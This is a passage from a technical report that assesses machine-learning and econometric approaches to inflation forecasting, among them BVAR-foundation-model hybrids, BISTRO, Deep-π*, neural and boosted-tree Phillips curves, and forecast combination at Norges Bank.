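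| Chronos-2 | 0.945 (1.101) | 0.937 (1.035) | 0.967 (1.077) | 0.979 (1.102) |

At one month, the Moirai correction lowers the BVAR's median ratio from 0.983 to 0.973, or about 1%. At twelve months, it lowers the ratio by 0.001. The hybrid improves more on Moirai's worst forecasts. At one month, Moirai's worst ratio is 1.436, and the hybrid's is 1.139. But the BVAR had no such failures, so the hybrid gives little extra protection to a bank that already runs a BVAR.

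The paper's tables contradict its abstract's claim that the hybrid produces "the most robust and accurate forecasts". At one month, the factor model, a decades-old linear method, has a lower median and a better worst case than either hybrid. Chronos-2 on its own beats both hybrids on both measures at every horizon. At every horizon, replacing Moirai with its successor, Moirai 2.0, improves the median at least as much as combining the old version with a BVAR, and the two are level at three months.

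Chronos-2's lead is somewhat suspect because a foundation model may have trained on the months it later forecasts. The factor model cannot have benefited from this kind of leakage, which *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) aims to remove.

The paper's claim that the econometric first step lowers the foundation models' errors for all series also cannot be right. Moirai's best ratio at one month was 0.703 on its own, while the hybrid's best was 0.734, so the hybrid was less accurate on at least one series.

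Two comparisons that a bank would want are missing. The first is with a plain average of the BVAR and Moirai forecasts, which would also dilute Moirai's worst errors. The second is with a correction from a simple autoregression fitted to the residuals. If that correction did as well, the bank would not need a foundation model with 311 million parameters for it.

### Why the gain fades with the horizon

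Carriero and colleagues attribute the results to how far the models succeed and fail on the same series. They correlated the BVAR's 120 RMSE ratios with those of each foundation model. At one month the correlation was 0.07 with TimesFM, 0.33 with Moirai and 0.52 with Chronos. By six months the correlations rose to 0.59, 0.76 and 0.84. They argue that a correction helps more when the foundation model does well on series that the BVAR forecasts badly, so the gain should be largest at one month.

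TimesFM's correlation with the BVAR is lowest at one month, but the correction lowers the median ratio by only 0.003 at that horizon, compared with 0.014 at three months. For Moirai, the reduction is 0.010 at both horizons.

Another problem is that the correlation compares accuracy across series, whereas the hybrid's correction has to predict errors over time within one series. Two models could have unrelated accuracy rankings across the 120 series and still both miss a surge in inflation by two points in the same months. Carriero and colleagues describe the errors as nearly orthogonal at short horizons, but their correlations do not establish that.

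A simpler explanation fits the twelve-month results well. This month's residuals barely help predict the residual a year from now, so the correction shrinks towards zero and the hybrid's forecasts move close to the BVAR's. At twelve months, the two models have almost identical medians (0.998 and 0.999) and worst cases.

### The results for prices

The hybrid's results for inflation are not in the paper. The appendix breaks the series into eight groups, one of them prices, but leaves out the hybrid, as well as Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0. These are the median RMSE ratios for the price series:

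| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| Factor model | 1.002 | 1.007 | 1.003 | 0.990 |
| Small neural network | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Moirai | 1.024 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| TimesFM | 1.010 | 1.015 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Chronos | 1.016 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.942 |

The pattern differs from that of the whole panel. One month ahead, where the hybrid is supposed to help most, all three foundation models perform worse than the autoregression. From three months on, Moirai and Chronos outperform the BVAR, and their advantage has not shrunk at twelve months.

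The results are starker for one important index, the US price index for personal consumption. At twelve months, Moirai's ratio is 0.82 and the BVAR's is 1.02. The BVAR is less accurate than the benchmark at every horizon for this index, so the correction in a hybrid would first have to make up that shortfall.

Pretraining may contribute little to the 0.82 result. The small neural network reaches 0.87 using only the last twelve months of the series as input and training only on earlier data. An autoregression with one lag is a weak benchmark for monthly price changes, and most of the gain may come from using more lags.

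Combining the models makes both the highest and lowest ratios less extreme. The appendix omits the hybrid, but the hybrid's overall range shows the effect in two cases. TimesFM's worst ratio at six months, 1.629, is for a price series. No ratio of the TimesFM hybrid exceeds 1.119 at that horizon, so adding the BVAR improved that forecast. Moirai's best ratio at six months, 0.600, is also for a price series, but the Moirai hybrid has no ratio below 0.648, so combining the models made that forecast worse.

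All the price series enter as monthly growth rates, so a twelve-month forecast is for the price change in a single month a year ahead. That is a noisier target than the year-on-year rate that central banks publish. The paper's results for 2020 to 2022 again cover only the separate models, so the hybrid has no published results for the inflation surge.

Forecasting related prices together may improve accuracy. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests a model of the same name on components of the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. The model was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when it forecast one component at a time, and it improved significantly when it received the related components together. A bank that builds a residual correction could likewise give the correction model the residuals for energy, food, goods and services together.

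### In-sample residuals and real forecast errors

The foundation model uses residuals from the months the BVAR was fitted to and predicts the BVAR's errors in other months. These errors can be quite different from the residuals, because estimation makes the residuals as small as the BVAR allows.

For an ordinary least-squares regression with k coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the average squared residual is σ²(1 − k/n), while the average squared error on new outcomes with the same predictor values is σ²(1 + k/n). With 300 months and 75 coefficients, these are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ². Each equation of a BVAR with 120 series and six lags has 721 coefficients, and the first forecasts use only 300 months of data. The prior makes the effective number of coefficients far smaller, but forecast errors could still be much larger than the residuals.

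Estimation also removes much of the pattern that a foundation model could use. The BVAR's coefficients absorb what they can of trends, persistent deviations and links with other series, so the residuals look more like noise than the actual forecast errors do. For example, a BVAR's forecasts might have been too low month after month in 2021. Once those months are in the estimation sample, the coefficients shift to fit them and the run of positive residuals weakens.

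The hybrid also corrects longer-horizon forecasts with predictions of the BVAR's one-month errors, which leaves out the errors accumulated from earlier months. In the simplest case, yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + rₜ, the error of a two-month forecast is rₜ₊₂ + φrₜ₊₁, but the published equations add only the predicted rₜ₊₂. If φ is 0.8 and the foundation model predicts residuals of 0.4 and then 0.3, the full correction is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62, about twice the 0.3 that the hybrid would add.

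A bank can avoid both problems by correcting real forecast errors. At each past date, it fits the BVAR to earlier data only, forecasts h months ahead, and stores the error once the outcome is known. The foundation model then receives the history of these errors, one series for each horizon. The drawbacks are that there are fewer errors to work with, and the latest twelve-month error comes from a forecast made a year ago. Carriero and colleagues used only in-sample residuals, so it is still unclear whether the gain would be larger than 1%.

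### Estimating both parts together

Fitting the BVAR first also makes the correction harder to learn. Suppose oil prices affect inflation only when they rise by more than 20%. A linear model fitted alone spreads that effect over all oil price changes. Its residuals then contain the part of the large effects that it missed and a spurious error for every small change, and the second model has to correct both.

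Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, estimate the linear and non-linear parts in one step:

yₜ = Axₜ + Λμ(xₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ contains 22 quarterly US series and xₜ their values in the previous two quarters. The term Axₜ is the usual vector autoregression. The vector μ(xₜ) contains at most eight non-linear functions, each the sum of 250 small regression trees, and Λ determines how strongly each function enters each equation. A function that responds to stress in credit markets could raise the forecast for one series and lower it for another. Sharing functions across equations limits overfitting because the model does not need a separate function for each of the 22 series. A prior pulls the entries of Λ towards zero, which switches off any function that the data do not support.

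Trees can also approximate a straight line, so the data alone do not determine how much of a forecast is linear. After estimation, Clark and colleagues move everything that a linear regression on xₜ could explain from μ into A. The forecast stays the same, but economists can now see how large its non-linear part is.

The model forecast about as well as a linear BVAR on artificial data that were linear, so the extra flexibility reduced accuracy very little. It forecast clearly better than the BVAR when the data had thresholds, waves or asymmetric responses.

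Using real data, Clark and colleagues forecast from 2002 to 2023 and compared energy scores, which measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities for all 22 series together. Lower scores are better. With eight functions, the ratio of the model's score to that of a linear BVAR was 0.99 one quarter ahead and 0.89 a year ahead. From 2020 to 2023, the ratios were 1.06 and 0.96.

Inflation forecasts improved less than those averages suggest. Before 2020, the density forecasts for the two inflation measures were about as good as the linear BVAR's. Afterwards they scored roughly 5% to 15% better, but over only sixteen quarters. The biggest and steadiest gains were for the Fed's policy rate. Both price indices enter the model as changes in the inflation rate, so the scores measure forecasts of whether inflation speeds up or slows down.

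Clark and colleagues are not quite consistent about how non-linear inflation is. They describe the non-linear part as an order of magnitude smaller than the linear part for all eight main variables, and as small and flat for inflation. But they also report that for consumer price inflation its standard deviation is more than 0.4 times that of the linear part, among the highest ratios they give. Perhaps both parts are small because changes in inflation are hard to predict.

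No test compares the joint model with the residual correction on the same data, but they suit different banks. The correction leaves an existing BVAR unchanged, and staff can turn it off. The joint model replaces the BVAR, but it produces density forecasts and can still trace the effects of a monetary policy shock. Clark and colleagues estimate that a large tightening lowers inflation by more than an equally large easing raises it, whereas a linear BVAR forces the two effects to be the same size.

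### BISTRO

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) built BISTRO, short for BIS Time-series Regression Oracle, by further training the foundation model Moirai on 4,925 economic and financial series from 63 economies. Koyuncu and colleagues report that training on the BIS data alone, without Moirai's general pretraining, gave weaker results.

BISTRO puts every series on a daily calendar by repeating the last published figure until the next release. This lets it combine daily oil prices, monthly inflation and quarterly GDP in one forecast. It processes the data in patches of 32 days, or about a month.

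Koyuncu and colleagues tested BISTRO on 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023, all of which they had kept out of the training data. For year-on-year inflation, the ratio of its RMSE to that of a one-lag autoregression averaged 1.17 at one month, 0.97 at three, 0.95 at six and 1.03 at twelve. The paper labels these figures medians, but its text gives a twelve-month median of 0.851. Its country-by-country table yields a twelve-month mean of 1.03 and a median of 0.94, and BISTRO had the lower RMSE in 32 of the 59 rows.

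The ratio varies widely across countries. At twelve months it is 0.48 for the United States, 1.18 for the euro area as a whole and 3.87 for Sweden. Each test window is only a year or two long, so a twelve-month ratio depends on a few overlapping forecasts. The comparison also does not include a BVAR. BISTRO projected persistent US inflation in June 2021, when the autoregression projected a return to the historical average, but that episode was in BISTRO's training data.

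BISTRO mainly makes conditional forecasts more convenient for a central bank. A BVAR can forecast inflation under a given oil price path only if oil is one of its variables. With BISTRO, the user can supply the path of any series alongside past inflation without re-estimating the model. Koyuncu and colleagues tried US oil price paths 3% below, 3% above and 9% above the actual one. A fall in oil prices moved the inflation forecast less than an equal rise, and the 9% rise had more than three times the effect of the 3% rise. The original Moirai's forecast did not respond to oil at all. The paths are hypothetical, so these forecasts can't be checked against outcomes, and oil prices can move by more than 9% in a single month.

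The responses are also correlations from past data, so interest rates pose the same problem as in the ECB's forest. The BIS's article *BISTRO* (2026) acknowledges that the model forecasts higher inflation if a user supplies a higher path for the policy rate.

The article uses BISTRO to forecast the US policy rate from the actual path of inflation. With data from 2011 to 2022 as context, when rates were mostly near zero, the model projected that rates would stay near zero. With data from 1986 onwards, it projected a sharp rise, slightly faster at first than the actual one. The two forecasts used the same inflation path and model parameters, and differed only in how many years of data the user supplied.

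## Putting a learned function inside an economic equation

Unlike a residual correction, a learned function inside an economic equation can give economists a reason for a change in the inflation forecast, because it estimates a term that already has a meaning. If that term is trend inflation and the estimate rises by half a percentage point, staff can tell the committee that inflation looks more persistent.

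In the version that imposes the least economic structure, economists choose the inputs from theory and use a learned function to estimate the shape of the relationship from data. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) uses sums of regression trees, as Clark and colleagues did, to estimate a monthly Phillips curve. The inputs are past inflation, the output gap, households' inflation expectations for the year ahead, and the excess bond premium, a measure of financial conditions. Because the trees can combine all four inputs, the forecast isn't automatically split into an expectations part and a slack part, as it is in some other models that build those parts into the equation.

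### A trend driven by 122 indicators

The UC-SV model can show that trend inflation has risen, but it attributes the rise to an unexplained shock. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, makes the trend depend on observed data instead. The ECB published the model, Deep-π*, in November 2026, though it covers US consumer prices, from 1970 to 2025. With τₜ for the trend, as in UC-SV, the equations are:

πₜ = φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φ₁₂πₜ₋₁₂ + (1 − φ₁ − … − φ₁₂)τₜ + σₜεₜ

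τₜ = 0.995τₜ₋₁ + 0.005nₜ

nₜ = c × tanh(g(xₜ)/c)

The first equation is an autoregression in which inflation returns to the trend. In the second, the trend moves a small step each month towards the innovation nₜ. In the third, a neural network g computes the innovation from 122 indicators xₜ, which cover jobs, output, housing, credit, interest rates, prices and share prices. The tanh function keeps the innovation between −c and c, so the trend can move by at most about 0.8 points a month.

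If the trend is 3% and the innovation is 53%, the new trend is 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 53 = 3.25%. Innovations have to be this large to matter because each has a weight of only 0.005. Only the trend that accumulates from them can be read as an inflation rate. Montes-Galdón fixed the 0.995 by hand, and this choice determines how the model divides inflation between the trend and temporary movements.

The network has nearly 10,000 parameters but only 671 months of data. To limit overfitting, Montes-Galdón penalises large weights, switches off random parts of the network during training, and averages five networks with different starting values. One version of the model, the encoder, uses only the current month's indicators. Another adds an attention step that first averages the indicators over recent months, giving more weight to months that resemble the current one.

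The same equations produce two trends, depending on what the training minimises. For the current trend, it minimises

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ)

where rₜ is the error in the first equation and p its probability density. This picks the trend that best fits inflation in the same month. For the forward-looking trend, it minimises

−(1/N) Σₜ Σₕ log p(πₜ₊ₕ − π̂ₜ,ₜ₊ₕ),  h = 1, …, 12

where π̂ₜ,ₜ₊ₕ is the forecast made in month t for h months later and N is the number of forecasts. This picks the trend that best predicts the following year.

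In estimates on the full sample, the forward-looking trend peaked at just over 7% in March 2021, eight to twelve months before the current trend did. Twelve-month inflation was still 2.6% at the time. Nobody could have used this peak as an early warning in March 2021, because training fits each month's trend to inflation over the next twelve months. The March 2021 figure therefore already reflects inflation up to March 2022.

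Montes-Galdón also re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. In these estimates, the forward-looking trend no longer peaked early. It peaked in June 2022, the same month as the current trend and twelve-month inflation. But the model did signal the rise early. In December 2020, the forward-looking trend was already around 4%, while twelve-month inflation was 1.3%.

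The table compares forecasts of average inflation over the next twelve months, made on twelve quarterly dates. The figures are RMSEs in percentage points.

| | Rise, 2021 Q1–2022 Q2 | Fall, 2022 Q3–2023 Q4 | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking trend, encoder | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Forward-looking trend, attention | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression, 12 lags | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
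| UC-SV | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Random walk | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Professional forecasters | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |

Over all 36 monthly dates, the network's RMSE for the next year was 0.82 to 0.85 times that of UC-SV, 0.74 to 0.76 times that of the random walk, and 1.04 to 1.07 times that of the autoregression, depending on the trend and version. The autoregression, with twelve past values of inflation, therefore forecast at least as well as the network, with 122 indicators. The difference between these two is not statistically significant, so a bank would lose little or no accuracy by using the network for its explanation, but it should not adopt the network for accuracy.

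In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2% over the next year (the October draft gives 2.2% and the ECB's November version 2.0%), while the model forecast nearly 4%. The outcome was 7.3%. The forecasters did far better than the model when inflation fell. The network had learned from 2021 that rising inflation follows a tight labour market, and in the third quarter of 2022 it still forecast about 8%.

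Every estimate, including the monthly re-estimates, uses the September 2026 version of the dataset rather than the vintage available at the time, so Montes-Galdón describes the re-estimates as "quasi-real time". The professional forecasters had only the figures published when they made their forecasts. Revisions could matter because employment contributed most to the rise in the current trend, at 41% to 52%, and statisticians revise payroll figures after first publishing them.

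The timing also depended on a training choice. The model trains its forward-looking trend on each month as soon as some of the following year's data is available. Montes-Galdón reports that if training had used only months with a full following year of data, the trend would have risen later in 2021 and stayed high longer in 2022. A bank designing the model in 2020 would not have known which choice would work better.

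In a linear version of the model, the forward-looking trend predicted the next year's inflation as accurately as the encoder's, but the current trend had a 14% larger RMSE. Both linear trends were more than twice as volatile from month to month as the encoder's. These differences overstate the value of non-linearity, because the linear version also lacked the random switching-off that makes the network's output smoother.

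### Neural-network Phillips curves

Deep-π* feeds all its indicators into one network, and economists work out afterwards how much each group contributed. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, instead separates the groups before training. He starts from a Phillips curve with coefficients that can change over time:

πₜ₊ₛ = θₜEₜ + γₜgₜ + ζₜcₜ + νₜ₊ₛ

Here E stands for expected inflation, g for the output gap, c for commodity prices and ν for noise. A separate sub-network, which Goulet Coulombe calls a hemisphere, produces each of the first three terms:

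| Component | Inputs to its sub-network |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | The date |
| Short-run expectations | Surveys of expected inflation, past inflation, other price indexes, the date |
| Slack | Labour market, industrial production, national accounts, the date |
| Commodities | Oil, gas and metal prices, the date |

The last layer adds the components, which is why expectations can have two sub-networks. Training adjusts all the sub-networks together so their sum predicts inflation as well as possible. The network isn't given an official output gap, so its slack component is whatever combination of activity data best helps predict inflation, given the other components.

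This produces the contribution γₜgₜ but not the gap and its coefficient separately. A contribution of 0.6 points could come from a gap of 2 with a coefficient of 0.3, or from a gap of 3 with a coefficient of 0.2. To separate them, Goulet Coulombe builds a second version in which the coefficient depends only on the date and the gap only on activity data. He also makes the coefficient non-negative, so that a stronger economy cannot appear as a negative gap, and scales the gap to vary as much as the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate. He acknowledges that any conclusions about the gap and coefficient individually depend entirely on these assumptions. For example, if the Phillips curve is steeper when the economy is tight, the steeper slope can only appear as a larger gap in this version.

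In the US data, activity contributed much more to inflation than in conventional Phillips curves. The network also forecast the 2021 upswing. In its estimates, the upswing came first from a jump in expectations and then from a strongly positive gap. Bank of England staff later applied the method to UK services inflation in *Dissecting UK service inflation via a neural network Phillips curve* (Bank Underground, 2023), which attributed much of the rise to goods prices and input costs, the momentum of services inflation, wages, and expectations.

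### Monotonicity constraints

Grouping the inputs does not separate demand from supply. If unemployment falls while inflation rises, strong demand is a likely cause. If both rise, a supply problem such as an energy shortage is more likely. A sub-network that receives unemployment data will learn a mixture of the two patterns.

A monotonicity constraint restricts the direction of a learned relationship. A function f is increasing in predictor xᵢ if

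f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …) ≥ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …) whenever xᵢ > xᵢ′

with all the other predictors unchanged. In a tree, the software enforces this by rejecting any split that would break the rule.

Here is an invented example with one predictor, wage growth, and at least two months in each group.

| Wage growth, % | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation that followed, % | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
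| Tree without constraint | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tree with constraint | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Without the constraint, the tree first separates the two months with the lowest wage growth, then splits the other four at wage growth of 3.75%. Its inflation prediction drops from 3.2% to 2.5% when wage growth rises past that point. If the constraint requires that predicted inflation never fall as wage growth rises, the tree can make the first split but not the second, so it predicts the average of the other four months, 2.85%, for each of them.

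The constrained tree fits the past less well, with squared errors that add up to 0.61, compared with 0.12 for the unconstrained tree. But if oil prices fell in the last two months, the unconstrained tree has attributed the effect of cheaper oil to wages. The constrained tree leaves an average error of −0.35 points in those months, which a later tree that uses oil prices can explain. If fast wage growth really did precede lower inflation, however, the constraint would wrongly assign that effect to another component.

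In *Blockwise Boosted Inflation*, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2025) use gradient-boosted trees with such constraints to forecast UK inflation. They arrange 54 monthly indicators in five blocks: global demand, domestic demand, global supply, domestic supply, and a trend that depends mainly on expectations, wages and services inflation. The forecast is the 2% inflation target plus the five blocks' contributions.

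Many activity indicators are in both a demand and a supply block, with opposite constraints. Lower unemployment can only raise inflation in the demand block and only reduce it in the supply block. Higher energy costs and supply-chain pressure can only raise inflation. The trend block has no constraints, although adding positive constraints gave similar results.

Each training round fits one small tree per block to the remaining errors and adds only 2% of each tree's prediction to the model. The order of the blocks changes at random each round, so that no block is always fitted first.

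With the constraints, the model estimates that weak demand pulled inflation down during the 2008 financial crisis. A version that puts all activity indicators in one unconstrained block shows no such effect, and its activity component drifts slowly over the years.

The model also produces an L-shaped Phillips curve, which is flat over most of its range and then steep. Buckmann and colleagues measure labour-market tightness by the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people, relative to its trend. Tightness adds almost nothing to predicted inflation at ordinary levels, but at the levels of 2022, a single labour-market indicator at a single lag adds 0.2 to 0.5 points. The constraint only forces the curve to slope upwards, so the bend comes from the data. Without constraints, the bend is still present but noticeably weaker.

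The published L-shaped curve is better evidence about what happened in 2022 than about what a bank could have forecast in 2021, because it comes from cross-validation over the whole period, in which the model predicts some months after learning from both earlier and later ones. When Buckmann and colleagues trained the model only on earlier months, it captured the non-linear effects only weakly and predicted too little inflation in the surge.

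These are the RMSE ratios against an autoregression with two lags, for monthly inflation at an annual rate:

| | 2000–2019: 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 2020–2024: 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with constraints | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Blocks without constraints | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Boosted trees without blocks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
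| Unobserved-components model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Averaged over the whole period, the results support Buckmann and colleagues' conclusion that economic structure does not reduce accuracy. But before 2020 the constrained model was the least accurate of the four at six and twelve months, and its advantage comes entirely from the five years that include the pandemic and the inflation surge. For the year-on-year rate twelve months ahead, its ratio was 1.12 before 2020 and 0.72 afterwards. The test uses revised data and ignores publication delays.

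### Large energy shocks

Central banks often "look through" an energy shock, leaving interest rates alone because they expect its effect on inflation to fade. Whether this is wise may depend on the size of the shock, but linear models assume that the effect is proportional to the shock's size. *Beware of large shocks!*, a 2025 ECB working paper by Bobeica, Holton and colleagues, drops that assumption for the euro area. In conference slides that May, Bobeica and colleagues explained that they did this because even large linear models left a notable share of the post-pandemic surge in inflation unexplained.

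One approach combines a vector autoregression with non-linear functions of a few underlying shocks, estimated with Bayesian machine learning. To tell the shocks apart, it restricts the signs and sizes of some effects and sets others to zero. For example, a sign restriction might require an energy supply shock to raise energy prices and lower output. A sign restriction applies to the response to a shock, whereas a monotonicity constraint applies to the link between an observed indicator and the forecast. The response can therefore have a causal meaning if the restrictions are right.

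Bobeica and colleagues find that inflation reacts disproportionately to large energy shocks. According to the paper's non-technical summary, the effect is strongest for energy and producer prices and weaker for consumer prices, and the model forecasts better than linear models. The researchers conclude that central banks can look through small supply shocks but not exceptionally large ones. The euro area has had few such large shocks, so the evidence for this advice is thin.

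### Several decompositions can fit equally well

The main objection to this design is that the data may not determine the components. Suppose a model forecasts 4% inflation as 2% plus 1.2 points from demand and 0.8 from supply. Another model that attributes 0.6 points to demand and 1.4 to supply makes the same forecast, so it will have the same error whatever inflation turns out to be. A committee might raise rates after seeing the first breakdown but wait after seeing the second.

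If a forecast is the sum of two components, D and S, then adding a function k to D and subtracting it from S leaves the forecast unchanged. This holds for any k that both components can reproduce, and there are many such functions because economic series move together. In Goulet Coulombe's network, every component receives the date, so a slow decline in inflation could be attributed to any of them.

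Opposite monotonicity constraints do not remove this freedom either. Suppose an activity indicator x is in both the demand and the supply block. A demand effect of 0.2x and a supply effect of −0.1x add up to 0.1x, but so do effects of 0.5x and −0.4x, and both pairs have the required signs. Because each new tree fits only the remaining error, training tends to find small effects, and if strong demand and improved supply offset each other, both estimated effects may be small.

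The breakdown depends partly on training details. Buckmann and colleagues found that blocks trained earlier receive a larger share. When they trained the trend first, its share grew considerably and the shares of demand and supply shrank, while the overall forecast hardly changed. Their explanation of the inflation surge also shifted in emphasis during 2025. *Boosted inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025), a blog post from May, attributes the surge to both global supply and domestic demand, with demand playing the smaller part. The September paper names global supply as the main driver.

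Goulet Coulombe points out that if the activity group had forty times as many series as the commodity group, ordinary scaling would favour the activity group before training began. To prevent this, he divides each input in his second version by the square root of the number of series in its group.

Deep-π* offers the clearest case. These are the contributions to the rise in the forward-looking trend from January 2019 to its peak, in percentage points:

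| | Encoder | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Total, including other groups | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The encoder points to a recovering economy and the attention version to the monetary expansion of 2020, yet the two forecast about equally well. Even in one set of five networks that shared a design and differed only in their random starting values, employment's contribution to the current trend ranged from 1.59 to 3.90 points.

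Some of the paper's conclusions depend on such choices. Montes-Galdón writes that the trends filtered out most of the movements in energy and commodity prices, because the price indicators contributed at most 0.7 points to the rise up to each trend's peak. That maximum applies to the versions with changing volatility. In the attention version with constant volatility, the price indicators account for 1.64 points of the current trend's 4.39-point rise up to June 2022.

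Goulet Coulombe answers the objection by noting that ordinary linear Phillips curves also keep slack and past inflation in separate terms, so his network adds no new assumption there. He also proposes training an unrestricted network on the same data as a test. If it forecasts better, the separation is probably wrong. The test can reveal a harmful restriction, but it cannot show which of two groupings is right if both pass.

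Buckmann and colleagues call their model predictive rather than fully structural, and say that its constraints do not directly identify structural shocks. They defend it by saying that the timing of each block's ups and downs and the shapes of the learned curves are robust to the order of training. That supports a statement such as "labour-market tightness added to inflation in 2022" better than one about how many percentage points it added.

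Montes-Galdón describes the contributions as statistical attributions, not causal effects, and treats the difference between the two versions as model uncertainty. A bank can measure that uncertainty by refitting its model with different starting values, training orders and groupings, and keeping every version that forecasts about as well as the best. For money and credit in the table above, the bank would then report a contribution of 0.7 to 2.8 points.

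## Combining several forecasts with weights

A weighted average uses only the models' forecasts, so a bank can combine a BVAR with a random forest without changing either model. The bank only has to choose the weights, and equal weights are surprisingly hard to improve on.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose two forecasts are right on average and have errors e₁ and e₂. If the first has weight w, the error of the combination is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. Squaring this and taking the average gives the error variance:

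w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two RMSEs and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two equally accurate forecasts with equal weights, the variance simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, because one forecast's error often offsets the other's. If ρ is 1, both forecasts have the same error every time, so averaging doesn't reduce the variance.

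In the ECB's backtest for core inflation six months ahead, the forest had an RMSE of 0.36 percentage points and the small BVAR 0.38. The table shows how accurate a combination of the two would be at different correlations between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | RMSE, equal weights | Best weight on the forest | RMSE, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.262 | 0.53 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.55 | 0.320 |
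| 0.8 | 0.351 | 0.63 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 0.361 | 0.77 | 0.358 |
| 0.98 | 0.368 | 1.76 | 0.355 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the plain average has an 11% smaller error than the forest alone, but this gain disappears at 0.9. High correlations seem to be common among economic forecasts, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out. They are to be expected for inflation, because an unexpected jump in energy prices makes every model's forecast too low.

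Each additional model improves the combined forecast less than the one before. If m equally accurate forecasts have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. When ρ is 0.8, averaging two forecasts reduces the RMSE by 5% relative to a single forecast, averaging ten reduces it by 9%, and no number of forecasts can reduce it by more than 11%. Adding one model whose errors are weakly correlated with the others' therefore helps more than adding many whose errors are highly correlated.

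### Optimal and equal weights

The best weight in the table comes from a formula that goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to w to zero gives

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This weight gives the combined forecast the lowest error variance of any fixed weight, provided the bank knows both RMSEs and the correlation. But the bank has to estimate them from past errors, and the resulting weights often produce less accurate forecasts than equal weights do. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

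The table may explain much of this. Up to a correlation of 0.9, the best weight lowers the RMSE by less than 1% compared with equal weights. Estimating the weights for m forecasts from T past errors also raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T. The ECB's backtest had about eighty quarterly forecasts, so the increase would be around 1.25% for two models. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight reduces the squared error by only 0.8%, so estimating it would make the combined forecast less accurate than equal weights, even before allowing for the overlap between the forecasts. For ten models, estimation would raise the expected squared error by about 11%.

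The estimates are also least reliable when the forecasts are similar. Clemen and Winkler warn that the estimated covariances of the errors can be quite unstable without a large dataset, particularly when the correlations are high. In the table, the best weight on the forest rises from 0.77 to 1.76 as the correlation goes from 0.9 to 0.98, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell those two correlations apart. A weight of 1.76 also means a weight of −0.76 on the BVAR, so a higher BVAR forecast would lower the combined forecast, which few committees would accept.

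Finally, the best weights may change over time. A model that predicts stable inflation may get a high weight after ten calm years, and that weight may be too high once inflation starts to move.

### Norges Bank's system

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, has worked on weighting models since 2006. Bjørnland, Jore and colleagues (2008), in *Improving and evaluating short term forecasts at the Norges Bank*, found that combining models improved on the individual forecasts. Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore (2011) describe a later system that combined density forecasts from three types of model. Its successor is SMART, the System for Model Analysis in Real Time.

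As Bowe, Friis and colleagues (2023), in *A SMARTer way to forecast*, explain, SMART contains about 500 models of core inflation. They belong to 15 groups, called ensembles: five of univariate models, four of small vector autoregressions, and two each of factor models, BVARs and single equations such as the Phillips curve. SMART first combines the models in each ensemble, then combines the ensembles. Both steps use the same procedure, separately for each horizon:

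1. Score every model by a discounted RMSE, √(Σᵢ 0.97ⁱeᵢ² / Σᵢ 0.97ⁱ), where eᵢ is its error i periods before the latest one. An error loses half its influence after 23 periods, or almost six years for a quarterly model.
2. Drop the least accurate models. SMART keeps half of a group of up to ten (at least three), a fifth of a group of up to a hundred (at least five), and twenty from anything larger.
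3. Weight the rest in proportion to 1/score.

These weights do not account for correlations between the models' forecast errors, and they are close to equal when the surviving models are similarly accurate. For example, RMSEs of 0.36 and 0.38 would give weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

Bowe and colleagues tested SMART by switching off each of its steps in turn. Dropping weak models made the inflation forecasts substantially more accurate at short horizons. Weighting the remaining models by accuracy rather than equally made little difference. Judging models only by their latest error made short-term forecasts much worse. If a bank adopts only one feature of SMART, it should therefore be the removal of weak models.

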